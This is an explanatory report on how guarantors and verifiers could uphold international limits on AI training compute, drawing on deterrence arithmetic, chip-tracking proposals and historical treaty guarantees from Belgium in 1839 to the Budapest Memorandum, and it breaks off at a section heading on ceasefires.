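# Shared guarantees and third-party verification for international AI agreements

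## What do guarantors and verifiers do in an international agreement?

A guarantor of an international agreement is a state or body that promises to act if a party breaks the agreement or if an attack on a party violates it. A verifier gathers and assesses evidence on whether a party, called the prover, keeps its commitments. Both roles often go to third parties, which take part in the agreement but do not accept its central limits. States have used third parties in peace settlements, neutrality treaties and arms control, and researchers now propose them for agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

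International agreements need guarantors and verifiers because rival powers can each gain by secretly breaking a limit that both would rather keep than race without. Suppose two powers, A and B, each score 3 if both keep the limit and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. A scores higher by racing whatever B does (4 rather than 3 if B keeps the limit, 2 rather than 1 if B races). The same is true for B, so both race and score 2. The same worry applies to AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect states to refuse limits on their own systems if they cannot trust others to limit theirs, because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

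A also worries that B will keep the rule for a while, build up what it needs and then withdraw openly. Inspectors can uncover secret cheating, but they help much less against an announced withdrawal because nobody needs to detect it. Only the prospect of a loss or a countermeasure can discourage B from withdrawing.

All of this assumes that both powers want the limit. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which works through a possible US-China agreement on monitoring AI training, states this condition openly. Both sides can gain from knowing what the other is doing if a small lead in AI is likely to fade. But if a large lead could become permanent, the leader has little reason to join, whatever the inspection scheme.

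### Five functions

An agreement that can hold between rivals needs a checkable rule, information, inspection, a judgement on compliance and a response to violations.

The rule has to describe something an outsider could find to be true or false. "No training run above a stated number of operations" meets this requirement, but "Develop AI responsibly" does not. The understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans should stay in charge of major military AI decisions doesn't meet it yet either, because neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A checkable rule can still miss its purpose. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model used fewer than X operations doesn't show whether X was the right number.

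Verifiers use information that the parties and others provide or leave visible, such as declarations of facilities, computer logs, sales records and satellite images. Inspectors check whether that information is accurate. Baker and colleagues divide this work into checking that declared activity matches its declaration and checking that no undeclared activity exists. The second task is harder, because an inspector who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

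Judgement is a separate step because evidence rarely settles the matter alone. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so either number would have left some doubt. Each figure reflected a political decision about how much doubt a government would accept. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

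Somebody then has to respond, which could mean closer inspection, a halt to trade in the relevant goods or, in the most serious cases, sanctions. The timing of the response matters as much as its severity. In Daley's phrase, a regime "provides information, not a warning" if it catches a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists three components: rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical mechanisms. That division suits the paper's purpose of comparing the mechanisms. A finer division is more useful for third parties, because the outsider best placed to inspect may be a poor choice to judge and a worse one to punish.

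### The roles open to third parties

Seven roles cover most of what outsiders can do.

| Role | What the third party does | Function it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Carries proposals between rivals, helps them word a limit both can accept, and may calm later disputes | Rule |
| Verifier | Collects evidence and tests it on site or by remote means | Information and inspection |
| Judge | Decides whether the evidence amounts to a breach | Judgement |
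| Guarantor | Promises in advance to act on a breach | Response |
| Host | Lends territory for talks, an inspectorate or a shared facility | Inspection |
| Supplier | Sells, tracks or withholds goods that the limited activity needs | Information and response |
| Funder | Pays for inspectors, equipment or inducements to comply | Inspection and response |

A supplier, whether a firm or a state, is unusual in being able to both see a violation coming and obstruct it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, describes one way this could work. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computers would check for that notice before granting access. The brief also describes a role for hosts beyond providing a place to meet. Rival parties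 could jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, where they could run sensitive checks without either controlling the machines.

One state can hold several roles, and if only a few states are willing to take part, they will probably have to. Some roles can conflict. A mediator that later becomes a guarantor may have to threaten a party whose trust it spent years earning. A state that both funds inspections and judges compliance can use the inspectors' budget to pressure them.

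### Why guaranteeing and verifying are different jobs

A little arithmetic shows how the two jobs depend on each other. Let G be what B gains from a violation that nobody catches in time, L what B loses if the response comes, and p the probability that inspectors catch the violation and the judge confirms it in time. Suppose also that a violation caught in time brings B no gain. Then cheating is a bad bet for B when

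pL > (1 − p)G.

If B would gain 10 from undetected cheating (G) and lose 10 if caught (L), the chance of detection (p) must be above one half to deter it. If guarantors can raise L to 40, p only has to be above one fifth. But if L is zero, even excellent inspectors won't deter B, because it loses nothing by trying. Guarantors can't deter B either if p is zero, however severe the penalty they promise, because the cheating is never detected.

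No government has these numbers, and p and L are not independent, because a judge who knows that a finding will trigger severe sanctions may hesitate over thin evidence, which lowers p. Still, the inequality suggests that a stronger guarantee can make up for lighter inspection, which matters for AI because lighter inspection exposes fewer secrets.

Verification without a guarantee warns A that trouble is coming, and A may be strong enough to respond alone. But A has no assurance that others will share the burden, and B may expect that they won't. If there is a guarantee but no verification, guarantors who would rather avoid a demanding duty can always say that the facts are unclear. A hostile guarantor can also use an unproven accusation as a pretext, so an honest prover has reasons to want a credible inspector too. The Scientific Advisory Board lists building confidence among the purposes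 of verification, alongside detecting and deterring violations, since verification gives a party a way to demonstrate that it has complied.

The jobs also call for different people, because a verifier needs technical skill, access and a reputation for impartiality, while a guarantor needs leverage and the will to use it. Nuclear inspection separates the two roles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends the inspectors, and its Board of Governors can report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes the same process for AI, in which serious or repeated violations would go to a multilateral body and participating states would then tighten export controls or cut off access to shared computing. Baker and colleagues have a related concern about devices that could both monitor a chip and disable it. They suggest requiring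 several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that whoever controls the monitoring tool cannot disable chips alone.

The Scientific Advisory Board sees the appeal of building checks into the hardware where rivals cannot find an auditor they both trust. The experts it cites disagree about the prospects, with estimates ranging from production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Even if the technology worked, it would replace an outsider only in providing information and inspection. As Daley argues, a cryptographic protocol can limit what a check reveals, but it cannot settle how much remaining risk a government should accept or who should rule on ambiguous evidence.

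### What inspectors would check in an AI agreement

Most AI models of the kind at issue are neural networks, which learn from large amounts of data in a process called training. A training run is one round of this process. Developers measure its size by the number of arithmetic operations, which is around 10²⁶ (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) for the largest models. AI chips are processors specialised for this arithmetic, and data centres are the industrial buildings that hold them, often by the tens of thousands, with their power supply, cooling and network links. Chips and data centres together provide compute, the capacity to train and run models. Running a trained model is called inference, and most chips that can do it can also train models. The *Summary* from MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt, therefore concludes that if states ban large training runs, they need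 some way to test an operator's claim to be doing only inference.

Most verification proposals focus on compute because it is easier to monitor and control than other parts of AI development. The standard argument, from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), rests on four properties. Outsiders can detect large amounts of compute because the buildings are big and use a lot of power. Whoever holds a chip can exclude others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Chips and their output are easy to quantify. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory.

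The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, expect further work to trace much of the remainder but still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Satellites reliably pick out data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common yardstick). At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container. Those estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide chips. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The biggest sites are becoming more conspicuous because the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according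 to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

A stricter cap on training is safer on paper but harder to police, because a smaller hidden site could break it. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, ten thousand chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, which is a long time to keep such a building secret. A thousand chips, too few for satellites to spot reliably, would reach 10²⁴ in about a month. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four cap training, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

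Compute is an imperfect measure because the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A cap at that level would therefore have allowed most of that year's Claude models. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities without a new training run by doing more computation when they answer. Companies are discussing other measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text before its later training. Loss is more informative about the model than a chip count, but it is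 harder for an outsider to check. An outsider can count chips from sales records and a visit to the building, while measuring loss requires some access to the model or trust in the developer's figures. Compute is therefore the better measure for rivals for now, provided the treaty lets them revise the limit.

### Two powers, five states and one inspectorate

Suppose states A and B agree that neither will carry out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, and that a yearly review may lower this cap. Both declare their large data centres and the chips inside. Five other states help uphold the cap. One of them mediated the talks, one hosts the inspectorate, one pays much of its budget, and two make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. All five sign as guarantors, and the inspectorate belongs to none of the seven states.

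One year the chip-making states report that B has received 400,000 H100-class chips, but B has declared only 370,000. The missing 30,000 could be in a warehouse, broken or resold. They could also be running in an undeclared building, in which case they would reach the cap in a little over three months at the rate assumed above. The inspectorate asks to see the delivery records and two suspicious sites, and B refuses entry to one of them, citing military secrets. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can define such a refusal as a violation in itself, as nuclear safeguards practice has tended to presume, so the inspectorate need not prove that an illegal run took place. The inspectorate's director, the five states by vote or a separate panel must still rule on the violation, and every step of the process uses up part of the three months. The guarantors have to act only after that ruling,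 when the chip-making states must stop deliveries to B and the other three must do whatever they promised.

No international AI agreement has such a structure yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals for governing compute as conceptual or in early negotiation.

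## What does a state promise when it guarantees a treaty?

A treaty guarantee can require anything from holding a meeting to going to war, depending on the few words that create the duty. Governments chose those words differently for Belgium in 1839, Luxembourg in 1867, the Rhineland in 1925, Cyprus in 1960 and Ukraine in 1994. In all five cases, a state that had promised to uphold the arrangement broke it, though five cases can't show how often guarantees hold.

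### Belgium, 1839: each guarantor for itself

Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, and five powers (Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia) supervised the settlement. Article 7 of the settlement, reprinted in *Primary Documents*, made Belgium an "Independent and perpetually Neutral State". The five powers guaranteed the articles by declaring, in a separate clause, that the articles had the same force as if they were part of the powers' own treaty. Lord Stanley, the British foreign secretary, explained this to the House of Commons in 1867, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

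The clause did not define what would trigger the guarantee or how it would be enforced, and it left open whether one guarantor had to act if the others refused. An earlier case gives a partial answer. The same five powers had made a similar promise in 1831, and a year later Belgium asked them to secure territory that the settlement had assigned to it. Prussia, Russia and Austria declined to use force, but Britain and France sent ships and troops anyway. Lord Derby, the prime minister in 1867, cited the episode in the House of Lords (Hansard, 4 July) as an example of a several guarantee, under which each guarantor must act even if the others do not, although three of the five guarantors had not acted.

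When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain supplemented the old clause with a *Treaty between Her Majesty and the King of Prussia*, signed on 9 August, and a matching treaty with France two days later. The French version, The London Gazette's *Treaty between Her Majesty and the Emperor of the French*, is far more exact than the old clause. If North German armies violated Belgian neutrality during that war, Britain would join France in defending Belgium with "her naval and military forces", but would take no part in the general operations of the war. One article sets out the trigger, the means and the limit of Britain's commitment. Both armies stayed out of Belgium, though they may have had their own reasons.

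In 1914 Britain had only the 1839 treaty. Germany wanted to march through Belgium to reach Paris quickly and asked Britain to disregard the "scrap of paper". Britain refused, Germany invaded, and Britain entered the war on 4 August. The guarantee failed to deter the attack, but Britain honoured it. It is harder to say how much the treaty influenced the British cabinet, because Britain also had strategic reasons to keep a hostile army away from the Belgian coast.

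### Luxembourg, 1867: a promise that needed everyone

In 1867 the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg belonged to the Dutch king but had a Prussian garrison, left over from the German Confederation, which had just dissolved. France tried to buy the territory, Prussia objected, and the two came close to war. France gave up the purchase, and Prussia agreed to withdraw its troops if the European powers guaranteed the duchy's neutrality.

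Stanley's draft for the 1867 London conference only had the powers "engage to respect" Luxembourg's neutrality. Count Bernstorff, the Prussian envoy, objected that this fell short of the guarantee everyone had accepted as the basis for talks. The conference then added a sentence placing the neutrality under the "collective guarantee" of the signatories, except Belgium, which was itself neutral.

Hansard's *Duchy of Luxemburg* records Derby telling the Lords, two days after the treaty was signed, that it gave Britain no "special and separate duty" of enforcement. A month later Stanley called it "limited liability". He argued that if the other guarantors joined Britain, nobody would dare violate Luxembourg's neutrality, and if they declined, Britain did not have to make up for them. On this reading, the guarantee gave Britain a right to make war but not necessarily an obligation.

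Derby's best evidence was a pair of treaties about Turkey. In March 1856 seven powers each promised to respect Ottoman territory and agreed to "guarantee in common" that everyone would keep the promise. Fifteen days later Britain, France and Austria guaranteed the same territory "jointly and severally" and agreed to treat any breach as a cause for war. The second treaty would have been unnecessary if the first had already bound each power to fight. Earl Russell, a former prime minister who took a wider view of Britain's moral duty, conceded the technical point, recalling that Russia had accepted the first treaty's wording on the understanding that it would not have to fight for Turkey.

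Derby also questioned the opposite reading. He asked whether Britain would have to fight both France and Prussia if their troops entered Luxembourg at the same moment, and how it could defend the duchy alone without a large army on the Continent.

Luxembourg lies between France and Germany, and both France and Prussia had signed the treaty guaranteeing its neutrality. On 20 June, as Hansard records, Derby said that if either of them broke the neutrality, the obligation on all the others "would not accrue". The Duke of Argyll objected that this reduced the guarantee to "a sham, and a farce", since every realistic invader had signed the treaty. Lord Houghton quoted Oxford's professor of international law, who held that the guarantors would owe help only where help was impossible. Earl Granville asked why, if Britain had promised so little, Prussia had been ready to go to war if the clause was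 left out, and why Stanley had agonised over it.

Derby had good reason to say that a collective guarantee obliges no guarantor to act alone. He also claimed that a breach by one guarantor releases the rest, but that doesn't follow. In July, Argyll offered a more sensible reading, that if one signatory invaded and the others jointly called on Britain, Britain would have a legal duty to join them. Britain would still not have to fight alone, and the invader could not block collective action against itself.

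Prussia also may not have known what it was getting. In the conference record that Derby read aloud, Bernstorff hoped for "the same guarantee" as Belgium enjoyed, and in a telegram quoted in the Commons, Bismarck, the Prussian minister president, asked for the same thing. Yet Derby asked why Prussia had chosen the word "collective" if it wanted the Belgian kind of guarantee. Russell reported people in Prussia saying that it was no use signing a treaty with England, because England would find a way out.

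In August 1914 Germany invaded both Luxembourg and Belgium, and Britain went to war over Belgium. On Derby's reading, the collective guarantee of Luxembourg could not operate because Germany was itself a guarantor. Britain's guarantee of Belgium was worded differently, but the stakes were different too, and the wording gave Britain a lawful reason to do what its interests already favoured. The MP who opened the Commons debate in 1867 had argued that Britain had no interest in who held Luxembourg, whereas its guarantee of Belgium stood on "very different ground".

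### Locarno, 1925: each alone, after a finding

The *Treaty of mutual guaranty between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy* (1925), negotiated at Locarno in Switzerland, removed the ambiguity of 1867 in its first article. The parties "collectively and severally" guaranteed Germany's frontiers with France and Belgium, and the demilitarised zone in the Rhineland, the part of western Germany where the Treaty of Versailles barred German forces. As outsiders, Britain and Italy owed help to whichever side was the victim, so in principle Britain might have had to defend Germany against France. The treaty did not protect Germany's eastern borders. As the UK Government's *What's the context?* (2015) explains, France signed separate assistance treaties with Poland and Czechoslovakia to make up for the missing German guarantee there.

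Article 4 set out two procedures. Normally, a party that alleged a breach would take it to the Council of the League of Nations. Once the Council confirmed the breach, each guarantor had to come "immediately to the assistance" of the injured state. If the breach was flagrant, a guarantor had to help before the Council ruled, but only once it had satisfied itself that the breach was an unprovoked act of aggression and that the crossing of a frontier, the outbreak of fighting or the massing of troops in the zone made immediate action necessary. The guarantors then had to follow any Council recommendation that all members other than the belligerents supported. Unlike Derby's version of the Luxembourg guarantee, this rule gave the attacker no vote.

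The Locarno guarantee is, on paper, the strongest of the five. On 7 March 1936 Germany announced that it no longer considered the treaty binding and sent troops into the Rhineland. The League of Nations Council found a violation on 19 March and notified the signatories. The duty to assist should then have taken effect, but no guarantor used force. The powers instead tried to negotiate a wider agreement, but failed. In 1937 France and Britain released Belgium from its obligations to them, and Germany promised in a separate exchange of notes to respect Belgian territory. Germany invaded Belgium and France in May 1940.

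The League Council took twelve days to find that Germany had broken the Locarno treaty by sending troops into the Rhineland in 1936. That is quick for an international body, so slow judgement was not the main reason the guarantee failed. One reason was that the treaty promised "assistance", and France did not send its own army into the Rhineland, so Britain and Italy had no French operation to assist. The treaty also allowed guarantors to act before the Council ruled, but the German troops had entered their own country's territory without crossing a frontier, so a reluctant guarantor could dispute that this was aggression. The treaty's wording does not fully explain the failure, because the guarantors had a clear duty after the Council's finding and the treaty set no penalty for ignoring it.

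### Cyprus, 1960: a right to act alone

Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed the territory and internal order of Cyprus when it became independent from Britain. The *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960) covers the island's independence, territorial integrity and security, and the "state of affairs" created by the basic articles of its constitution. Those articles divided power between the Greek Cypriot majority and the Turkish Cypriot minority. Cyprus promised not to unite with any other state, and the guarantors promised to prohibit activity promoting union or partition.

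Under Article IV, the response clause, the guarantors must consult after a breach on the "representations or measures" needed. Where joint action "may not prove possible", each guarantor "reserves the right to take action with the sole aim of re-establishing" the order of 1960. The clause therefore requires the guarantors to consult but only permits them to act. It doesn't appoint an outside body to decide whether a breach has occurred or whether joint action is impossible, so each guarantor can decide for itself.

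A very wide range of events could also trigger the guarantee, because guaranteeing a constitution could turn a domestic quarrel into a treaty breach. A legal opinion by Mendelson, which the Turkish Foreign Ministry publishes, traces the trouble to 1963, when the Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios, sought to change the constitution, including parts nobody had the power to amend. When the Turkish Cypriots withheld approval, he purported to enact laws that were incompatible with the constitution.

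The negotiators apparently left it unclear on purpose whether "action" included force. *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus* (Kareklas, 2022) relies on the historian Stephen Xydis, who interviewed the Greek negotiators. Turkey wanted the clause to mention "military" action. Greece answered that the UN Charter forbade military action without a Security Council decision. The negotiators left the word out, and each side kept its own interpretation. Xydis had only the Greek account, and the participants made no official record of the summit.

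On 15 July 1974 officers backed by the military government in Athens overthrew Makarios. Because Greece, a guarantor, had caused the breach, joint action by all three guarantors was close to impossible. The Turkish prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London two days later to propose acting with Britain. Britain declined, and Turkish forces landed in Cyprus on 20 July. Ecevit said that Turkey was "fulfilling her legal responsibility", although the treaty gave it only a right to act.

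Turkey's defenders have a real legal argument that a state can consent by treaty to armed intervention on its territory. Kareklas cites older authorities and the more recent jurist Ian Brownlie for this view. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly at first described the landing as the exercise of a treaty right. When MPs asked whether Britain had a legal right to use force, the British foreign secretary replied, "I dare say legally we had".

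Kareklas counters that the ban on the use of force in the UN Charter is a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside by treaty. Mendelson responds that before 1969 lawyers still disputed whether such norms existed, and that even if Article IV later became invalid, the rest of the treaty could survive. Elihu Lauterpacht, who advised the Cypriot government in 1964, held that the treaty was valid but gave no right of armed intervention. On the day of the landing, the Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention.

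In August, after talks in Geneva, Turkey launched a second offensive. It came to hold more than a third of the island, and its forces stayed. This can be judged without settling the peremptory-norm dispute. Whatever "action" meant, the treaty permitted it only to restore the order of 1960, and a lasting division of the island is close to the opposite of that. But the treaty set no time limit on a guarantor's presence and gave no body the power to make it leave.

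Britain's conduct shows that a guarantor with only a right to intervene can choose not to. A parliamentary committee concluded that Britain had the legal right, the moral obligation and the military capacity to intervene, and that the government refused to explain why it had not. Hugh Foot, who signed the treaty for Britain, told the Lords in 1983 of his "dismay and shame". The same clause had let one guarantor with an interest in the outcome justify an invasion and let another do nothing. According to the Cyprus Mail's *The influence of guarantors in Cyprus talks* (2025), the provision for separate action has been very controversial.

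### Ukraine, 1994: assurances instead of guarantees

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. According to OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*, Ukraine's parliament agreed to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons only if the nuclear powers gave it security guarantees in a legal document. In December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession* (1994) with Ukraine, better known as the Budapest Memorandum.

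American officials chose the word "assurances" for the Budapest Memorandum because, to them, a guarantee implied a commitment to use military force. CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024), from a security research centre at Stanford, adds that the US Senate would probably not have approved such a commitment. At a conference described in the Belfer Center's *Ukraine Illuminated* (2019), the former American negotiator James Timbie recalled that Secretary of State James Baker was "adamant" on the point. Baker agreed only to repeat promises Washington had already made in documents such as the UN Charter, which is why the three powers "reaffirm" their commitments throughout the memorandum.

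Most of the memorandum's commitments are promises of restraint. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion against it, and not to use nuclear weapons against it except in narrow circumstances. Diplomats call a promise not to attack a negative assurance and a promise to help a positive one. The memorandum contains one positive assurance, to seek immediate Security Council action if Ukraine suffers or faces aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". CISAC's summary omits the nuclear condition, which matters because Russia attacked with conventional forces. Russia can also veto the Council's decisions. The signatories' only other obligation is to consult when a question arises about the commitments.

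This is close in substance to Stanley's draft for Luxembourg, in which each power would only have promised to respect the duchy's neutrality. Prussia rejected that draft as too weak. Ukraine had less bargaining power, and CISAC believes the talks would have deadlocked if Ukraine had insisted on firmer terms.

The choice of the word "assurances" also caused a dispute. Borys Tarasyuk, a Ukrainian diplomat at the time, says that Ukrainian does not distinguish assurances from guarantees. The Ukrainian and Russian texts, which have equal standing with the English one, use words that normally mean "guarantees", and so does the UN's French translation. But a different title would not have changed much, because none of the six paragraphs, in any version, obliges anyone to defend Ukraine.

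Russia broke its promises of restraint when it seized Crimea and fought in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine in 2014, and again when it launched a full invasion in 2022. Whether Britain and the United States also broke their promises is more disputed. Tarasyuk believes they did, though he does not consider this comparable to Russia's violations. CISAC disagrees, and the text supports it, because neither country had promised troops. During the talks, American negotiators had told Ukraine that Washington would act if Russia violated its commitments, but would not send American forces. Neither side discussed specific steps. CISAC considers American military and financial aid, well over $100 billion in about three years, consistent with those statements. The memorandum did not require any of this aid. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty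 pledges anymore*, called the memorandum synonymous with "a failed security arrangement".

### The choices in the wording

The table lists the operative terms of the five guarantees and of the more exact treaty that Britain and France signed about Belgium in 1870.

| Guarantee | Trigger | Duty or right | Alone or together | Permitted means | Limits on the guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 1839 | Not defined | Duty | Each alone, on the British reading | Not defined | None in the guarantee clause |
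| Belgium, 1870 (Britain and France) | North German armies violate Belgian neutrality during the war | Duty to co-operate in Belgium's defence | Britain with France | Naval and military forces | Britain takes no part in the wider war |
| Luxembourg, 1867 | Violation of neutrality | Duty to respect it; on Derby's reading, discretion to enforce it if a signatory is the violator | Together only | Not defined | Each must respect the neutrality |
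| Locarno, 1925 | A League Council finding, or a flagrant breach that calls for immediate action | Duty | Each alone | "Assistance", not defined | Must follow Council recommendations that all members except the belligerents support |
| Cyprus, 1960 | Any breach of the treaty, with no body to confirm it | Duty to consult, then a right to act | Together if possible, otherwise alone | "Action"; the parties dispute whether this includes force | Sole aim of restoring the 1960 order; no promotion of union or partition |
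| Ukraine, 1994 | For Security Council action, aggression with nuclear weapons; for consultation, any question about the commitments | Duty to seek Council action and to consult | No joint enforcement mechanism | Diplomacy | No force or economic coercion against Ukraine, with an exception for self-defence |

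## Do outside guarantees keep agreements alive?

A guarantee can be worth having even if guarantors sometimes fail to act, because it only has to make parties expect to do worse by cheating than by complying. Political scientists have looked for this effect in civil wars, ceasefires between states and military alliances. Most of the evidence favours guarantees, but the size of the effect is uncertain, mainly because guarantors choose which agreements to back.

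### The chance that cheating brings a penalty

State B may keep its gain from cheating, G, even if others catch it, as it might after training and copying a forbidden AI model. It then does better by complying when

G < PL,

where L is its loss if the guarantors respond and P is the probability that they do. P is the product of the probabilities of detection, a confirming judgement and a response, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. If they are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, then

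P = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

Inspectors in this example miss only one violation in ten, but B still escapes punishment almost two-thirds of the time, so the penalty has to be about 2.8 times the gain to deter B.

Even perfect inspectors would raise P only to 0.40, whereas guarantors who responded nine times in ten would raise it to 0.65. At 0.65, a penalty of about 1.5 times the gain would be enough. Governments may still prefer to spend on inspectors, because they can buy inspection more easily than political will.

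B acts on its own estimate of these probabilities, so a guarantor that fully intends to respond but keeps its intentions vague may fail to prevent the violation and then have to respond anyway.

### Why adding guarantors can backfire

If each of five guarantors would respond with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the probability that at least one responds is 1 − 0.3⁵ = 0.998, but the probability that all five respond is only 0.7⁵ = 0.17. A several guarantee, which binds each guarantor to act on its own, is therefore far safer than one that needs all five, provided a single guarantor can hurt B enough. If B can buy what it needs from any guarantor that stays out, the penalty works only when all five respond, whatever the treaty's wording. If any three are enough, the probability is 0.84.

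These figures hold only if the guarantors decide independently, which governments rarely do. They watch one another and may all depend on trade with the violator. If all five always made the same choice, the chance of any response would be 0.7, the same as with a single guarantor.

Guarantors may also wait for each other, a problem that game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each of N guarantors gains b if anyone punishes B, and whoever does the punishing pays a cost c. A guarantor that acts ends up with b − c. One that waits gets b, unless all the others wait too. If each guarantor waits with probability q, acting and waiting are equally attractive when

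b − c = b(1 − qᴺ⁻¹), which means qᴺ⁻¹ = c/b.

The chance that nobody acts is qᴺ, which equals c/b raised to the power N/(N − 1). The table gives the results when c/b is 0.3.

| Number of guarantors | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that nobody acts if each acted independently with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
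| 5 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.000006 |

Going from two guarantors to five more than doubles the risk that nobody responds, because each has more reason to leave the job to someone else. Real governments talk to each other, so they choose less blindly than the model assumes. In the model, two remedies reduce the risk. A treaty can name one guarantor that must act first. If that guarantor expects nobody to step in for it, it has a reason to act, since it gains more from a response than it loses by acting. The treaty can also penalize waiting. If every guarantor that waits loses 0.1b, whatever the others do, the chance that none of the five acts falls from 0.22 to 0.13.

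In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, the political scientist Barbara Walter (1997) similarly argues from historical cases that a state finds it harder to make a credible promise when it shares responsibility through a multilateral organisation, because any member's hesitation makes the former enemies doubt the whole operation. Uganda's peace accord of December 1985 relied on Kenya, Tanzania, Britain and Canada for peacekeepers. Britain and Canada declined, and the parties never carried out the terms.

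### Civil wars

Between 1940 and 1990, according to Walter, 55 per cent of wars between states ended in negotiation, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. She argues this is because two states can sign a peace and keep their armies, while the sides in a civil war have to merge or disband theirs. While they do so, neither side can punish a breach or survive an attack. In 1977 Robert Mugabe, a leader of the rebels fighting white rule in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, said he would rather give the white leader Ian Smith every seat in parliament than leave him the army. Mugabe's side signed a settlement in 1979 only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them there until a new government took office.

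Walter tested the idea on 41 civil wars. She counted a settlement as successful if it was negotiated by all the combatants, left the opposition intact and stopped the war for at least five years. A guarantee could be anything from a leader's public promise to a force of more than 10,000 soldiers.

| Civil wars, 1940–90 | Successful settlements with a guarantee | Successful settlements without one |
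|---|---|---|
| All 41 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 35 |
| The 17 with serious negotiations | 6 of 6 | 2 of 11 |

The correlation between guarantees and success was 0.84 across all the wars and 0.78 among those with negotiations, where 1 would be a perfect match. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if guarantees had nothing to do with success, the chance that all six would fall among the eight successful settlements is about 1 in 440. Mediation had almost no correlation with success once talks had begun (−0.06). Long and bloody wars were more likely to end in a settlement across the full set, but not among the wars with negotiations, so Walter suggests that such wars lead leaders to negotiate without making the talks succeed.

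The perfect record of guarantees depends partly on how Walter classified the cases. Chad's warring factions signed an accord in 1979 that promised a peacekeeping force from Guinea, Benin and Congo. The force didn't arrive on time, the new government collapsed within months, and Walter counts Chad among the wars without a guarantee. That classification is reasonable for testing whether a guarantor's presence helps. But a state deciding whether to rely on a promise needs to know how often promises fail, and for that purpose Chad is a failed guarantee, which would make the record six out of seven. Walter counts Lebanon in 1976 as a success backed by 30,000 Syrian troops, but that is doubtful too, because historians usually date that civil war from 1975 to 1990.

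The more serious worry is that outside powers may offer guarantees only where peace is likely anyway. Suppose there are ten easy agreements, which survive 90 per cent of the time, and ten hard ones, which survive 30 per cent. Guarantors back eight of the easy ones and two of the hard ones, and their backing has no effect. On average, 78 per cent of the guaranteed agreements will survive, against 42 per cent of the rest. A researcher who compared the two groups would see a large difference that the guarantees did not cause.

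Walter tried to address this objection by looking only at wars with negotiations, which removes the hopeless cases in which nobody was talking. She also examined individual talks and found that the parties often settled land reform or elections first and then got stuck on security. In Uganda, the two sides had already agreed on a new army and on dividing power when the accord failed for lack of peacekeepers. But Britain and Canada may have stayed away because they expected the accord to fail, so the Ugandan case fits both explanations.

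Walter also found that guarantees and the terms of a settlement can partly substitute for each other. The weakest guarantee in her set was the Ethiopian emperor's personal promise to Sudanese rebels in 1972. It accompanied detailed terms that gave southern Sudan its own government and half the posts in the army's southern command. In Lebanon in 1958, the political deal was little more than a four-person cabinet, but 14,000 American troops backed it. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but in her later book, *Committing to Peace* (2001), Walter treats guaranteed shares of power as a requirement alongside security guarantees.

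### Ceasefires and peacekeepers

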